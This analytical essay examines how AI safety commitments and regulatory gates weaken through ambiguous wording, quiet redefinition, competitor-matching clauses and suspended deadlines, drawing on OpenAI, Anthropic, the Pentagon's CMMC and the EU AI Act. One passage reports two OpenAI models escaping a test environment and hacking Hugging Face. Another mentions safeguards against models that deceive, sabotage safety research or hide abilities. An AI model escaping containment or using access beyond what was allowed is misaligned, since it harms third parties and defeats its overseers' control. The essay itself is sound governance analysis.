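Staff at Marshall also wanted to clear their list, so in December 1985 they asked the contractor to close problems that had been open for six months or more. The contractor proposed closing the seal problem and gave 17 reasons, some of which were plans for future tests. It admitted that a full solution would take some time. Mulloy said he had rejected the proposal, but two entries in the tracking system wrongly recorded the problem as resolved or closed. A target for closing old items can therefore lead to an unmet gate being recorded as met.

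### A safeguard with two readings

In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold, but activated the associated safeguards as a precaution. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had left out one set of these safeguards, the protections against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group claimed that this omission violated California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

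The dispute is about one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In the risk column, OpenAI wrote that a model with High cyber capability could evade the company's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. In the safeguards column, it required protections against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" but did not mention autonomy.

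OpenAI argued that the condition in the first column also limits the second. On this reading, a model without long-range autonomy doesn't need the extra protections. The company told Nolan that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had tried to clarify the language in the safety report released with the model.

The critics' reading fits the text better than this one, because OpenAI put no such exception in the column that lists what it must do. The exception would have some logic, since a safeguard does little good if the risk is absent. The critics' complaint also has a gap, because the row ties these protections to large-scale use inside the company, not to public release. To tell whether the requirement applied, outsiders would need to know how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model.

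OpenAI also treated two uncertain results in opposite ways. It could not confirm whether the model had High cyber capability, so it assumed that it did. It had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, but concluded from substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts that the model lacked it. If unclear results count as bad, the model needed the protections until OpenAI could show that it lacked long-range autonomy.

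California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and by early December 2026 there was no public sign of enforcement, so it is still unclear what the dispute means. OpenAI could have avoided it by publishing its clarification a month before the release, since SB 53 lets a developer amend its framework. Outsiders could then have objected before the model was in use.

A second dispute followed in July, after two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that one of them seemed to have met the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. At that level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The definition of the threshold depends on terms that are open to dispute, such as "novel" and "hardened targets".

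The threshold came up again in August, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, but let some work on Astra continue under stricter controls. Whether this counts as the required halt depends on whether "cannot rule out" is the same as reaching the threshold, and on whether the new controls meet a "Critical standard" that the 2025 framework never defined. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical capability, but on 18 August it was still promising a revision.

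Unclear wording also makes it easier to reclassify a system, as when federal agencies decided that some of their AI tools were not high-impact. A rule-writer can find many of these problems in advance by asking two people who don't work together to read the text and decide which of a few hypothetical models need a safeguard. If their answers differ, the wording needs revision.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

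Anthropic published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes its promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company advanced faster than it could follow the necessary safety procedures. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company had committed to pause both development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level.

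Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. It now separates its own plans from the stricter measures it recommends for the industry. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research:

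| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead over every competitor | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong protections | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A close competitor has weak protections | No delay |

The last row follows from the other two. It is probably the most likely situation, because the leading companies are close together and one careless competitor is enough to end the second promise.

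Anthropic gave three reasons for the change besides the risk of falling behind less careful rivals. First, the thresholds were ambiguous in practice. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory study was also inconclusive, and more powerful models had arrived by the time it ended. Second, governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, the highest protections might be impossible for a single company, and Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 security was not currently achievable.

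The company added that it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. This is a fair point in its favour, because outsiders can at least see that the gate has gone when a company rewrites its policy openly. They might otherwise keep relying on a gate too loosely defined to restrict anything.

The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises from AI companies worthless. Calling them all worthless goes too far, because the old policy did push Anthropic to build its ASL-3 protections. But the critics are right about the promise to pause. Such a promise matters mainly when a company has a lot to lose by stopping, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before that situation arose.

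Anthropic recently delayed pretraining when it wasn't clearly required to, which is good evidence that the company will sometimes pause without having promised to. Customers and governments still need a promise, because they can't plan around a pause that the company could choose to skip next time.

Four more versions had followed by July. In the April revisions, Anthropic noted that it might pause even in other situations, and it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of the risk reports. In July, Anthropic narrowed the trigger for automated research. If AI greatly speeds up research but other obstacles slow progress by as much, the company will not consider the threshold crossed. The change is defensible because Anthropic wants the threshold to capture runaway acceleration, but it also shows that a developer can weaken a gate by redefining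 its threshold while leaving the attached promise unchanged.

The board has to approve changes in consultation with the trust, and Anthropic has to publish each new version by the day it takes effect. That rules out secret changes but gives outsiders no time to object.

Developers now keep separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. It described the *Preparedness Framework* as including internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework too. Keeping the documents separate may let a company experiment more freely with promises that can't lead to a fine. But anyone relying on a gate should check which document contains it, because a company may be able to rewrite the voluntary one without changing its legal obligations.

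### Permission to follow a rival down

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in an area if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that lowering the requirements will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

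The conditions make this a better clause than a general right to match competitors. The public admission is especially useful because it gives critics something specific to dispute. But requiring OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival is a weak limit if the rival is reckless. Suppose OpenAI's filter stops 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and the rival's stops 20. OpenAI could weaken its filter to stop only 30 and still be more protective than the rival, while letting through 70 times as many dangerous requests as before.

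The condition on overall risk is therefore the main constraint, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it is met. Its internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them, but no outsider has a veto. Anthropic's policy doesn't give an outsider a veto either, but it is stricter in requiring both the board and the trust to explicitly approve the risk report if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

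### Rules that the authorities suspended

On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC, which was due to begin on 10 November and would have required many more contractors to get an independent assessment. According to the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the programme had created "prohibitive compliance costs" and was driving innovative companies out of defence work. The department cited reports from the Small Business Administration but gave no figures for the cost or for the number of companies that had left.

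Contractors still have a duty to protect government data, and self-assessments and some assessments by government staff continue. But the Pentagon has, in effect, suspended the wider use of independent checks on that duty. This is a serious loss, given how badly some contractors have overstated their own scores.

The cost argument still deserves some weight. An assessment has fixed costs, because someone has to examine the same 110 requirements whether the contractor has 20 employees or 20,000. If it cost $100,000, a firm with $1 million in yearly revenue would spend 10% of that revenue, while a firm with $1 billion would spend 0.01%. Small firms may leave the market, which doesn't make any system safer if the Pentagon then buys from a worse supplier.

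The department gave a task force 60 days to gather industry comments and recommend "realistic, scalable security measures". According to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), by late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's long-standing problems. A company that paid early for an independent assessment has gained less from it than it expected, and may be slower to prepare next time.

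The European Union postponed a much broader set of duties. Its AI Act imposes requirements on *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The new dates, listed in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, are:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment, education and migration | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
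| Systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before the first deadline. Companies had some warning, because the European Commission had proposed the change in November 2025 and Parliament had adopted it in June. But for months they had to decide whether to prepare for the original deadline or count on a delay.

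The duties were delayed partly so that companies would have standards and guidelines before having to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. This is reasonable, since a company can't easily show that it meets a requirement when nobody has settled how to measure it. But the original timetable depended on work that others had not finished, and the new one could fail in the same way if the standards are late again.

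### When a gate costs too much

These cases support the best argument against strict gates. If a requirement is too expensive or covers too much, the authority may eventually abandon all of it, including the parts that were worth the cost. A modest rule that lasts could prevent more harm than a strict one that officials suspend just before it takes effect. Anthropic's pause promise is partly an example too, because the company feared it would be unable to provide the higher-level protections alone.

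AI safeguards can be expensive. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covered, and said that stronger security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. If a developer has to meet such costs for every small model, its objections will be reasonable, and a legislature may listen.

Some gates may still hold. The same European law that postponed the high-risk duties, a broad set of procedures, also extended the short list of prohibited practices, including by banning "nudification" tools. The comparison is imperfect, because a ban on a notorious product costs most companies nothing. Still, five requirements that each prevent a severe harm are easier to defend than a hundred that include minor ones such as visitor logs.

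A short list is also harder to attack through its weakest item. If a law groups the weapons evaluation with staff training, one foolish delay over a training certificate can discredit both. The list should therefore leave out anything that can safely wait under a remediation plan.

The authority also needs enough assessors before the gate takes effect. If developers submit 30 models a year and the approved assessors can examine only 20, the backlog after two years will be 20 models, a full year's work, and officials will be under pressure to waive the assessment or drop it. A year of voluntary assessments beforehand would show how long each one takes and how many assessors the system needs. The gate should still have a fixed start date and money set aside for the assessors, or opponents could postpone it indefinitely by refusing to pay for them.

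Developers should have fewer duties when their models pose less risk. SB 53's main duties apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. This threshold protects small firms, but revenue is only a rough guide to danger, since a small company might build a model that designs pathogens and a large one might sell a harmless scheduling tool. A better rule would start with an inexpensive test for every developer and require the expensive evaluation, security and monitoring only from those whose models come close to a dangerous capability.

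### Changes that bind only the next model

Developers and regulators need to be able to change their rules, because some tests will become useless and some requirements will turn out to be mistakes. They can avoid weakening a gate at the last moment by applying a looser rule only to models whose training begins after the rule is published. A stricter rule could apply immediately if delay would be dangerous.

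Under this arrangement, Anthropic could not have applied its narrowed ASL-3 standard to Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's clarification would have applied to the successor to GPT-5.3-Codex, but not to GPT-5.3-Codex itself. Developers could otherwise avoid the rule by calling a change a clarification, so a clarification has to count as a change whenever it lets through a model that a reasonable reader would have thought the old text blocked.

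Developers might try to get around this by labelling a new model as an update to an old one. If further training adds a dangerous ability, the rule should therefore require the developer to test the model as a new one, but still hold it to the old requirements even if they have since been loosened. This will sometimes hold a model to a requirement that everyone now considers pointless. The developer can then ask for a waiver, which is better than quietly rewriting the requirement because a waiver covers only one model and someone has to sign it.

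### Gates and competition

When developers share a common gate, they are less tempted to lower their standards because a rival did. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier, to require monitoring for serious incidents while developers train and test new models, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The Hugging Face hack had not triggered the existing law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

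In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the duties OpenAI requested could become a "moat" that protects established companies, since smaller rivals would have to pay for extra staff, technology and review committees. OpenAI made much the same argument in 2025, when it opposed state rules and warned that early-stage teams often can't absorb such costs. Kimura also accepted that the protections may be necessary.

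Regulators should judge a proposed rule by the harm it prevents, because a rule can benefit its sponsor and still be right. They can reduce the advantage to large companies by letting small developers rent a secure test environment or share an approved monitoring service. They shouldn't exempt small developers from a gate against permanent harm, because the harm to a victim is the same whatever the developer's size.

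California's rules also can't stop every foreign developer from publishing a similar model elsewhere. That is a reason to seek agreement between governments, and sometimes to relax a gate when a comparable model is already available to anyone. Someone other than the developer that wants to release its own model should make that decision, based on a test of the rival's model.

### Who may grant a waiver

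Someone has to have the power to waive a gate. Suppose criminals are shutting down hospital computers, and the only model likely to find the flaw they are using has not been fully evaluated. If nobody can lawfully permit a limited use of it, someone may relabel the model as a pilot or decide that the gate doesn't apply.

The person responsible for the launch date shouldn't have this power. Mulloy was responsible for having the boosters ready, and he also decided whether the constraint on them applied. If the potential harm is reversible, a committee of the company's board could decide, as long as its members' pay doesn't depend on the release. If the harm would be severe and permanent, a public authority should decide.

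Governments also face pressure to deploy models on schedule. The Pentagon, for example, is in a hurry to get new models to its forces, so it would be a poor judge of whether its own suppliers need a waiver. The authority that grants waivers should neither sell the model nor plan to use it, and it should have its own technical staff so that it doesn't depend on the applicant's account.

Each waiver should cover one model and one use and end on a fixed date, and the authority should publish its reasons, except for details that would help an attacker. A more senior official should decide on a second waiver of the same requirement. If someone asks for a third, the authority should have to either enforce the requirement or openly propose to abolish it. Under this rule, NASA's senior managers would have heard about the booster seals at the second waiver, months before the Challenger disaster.

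Decisions about what a rule covers need approval from the same person who approves waivers. An official who can decide alone, without giving reasons, that the rules don't cover a system will seldom request a waiver.
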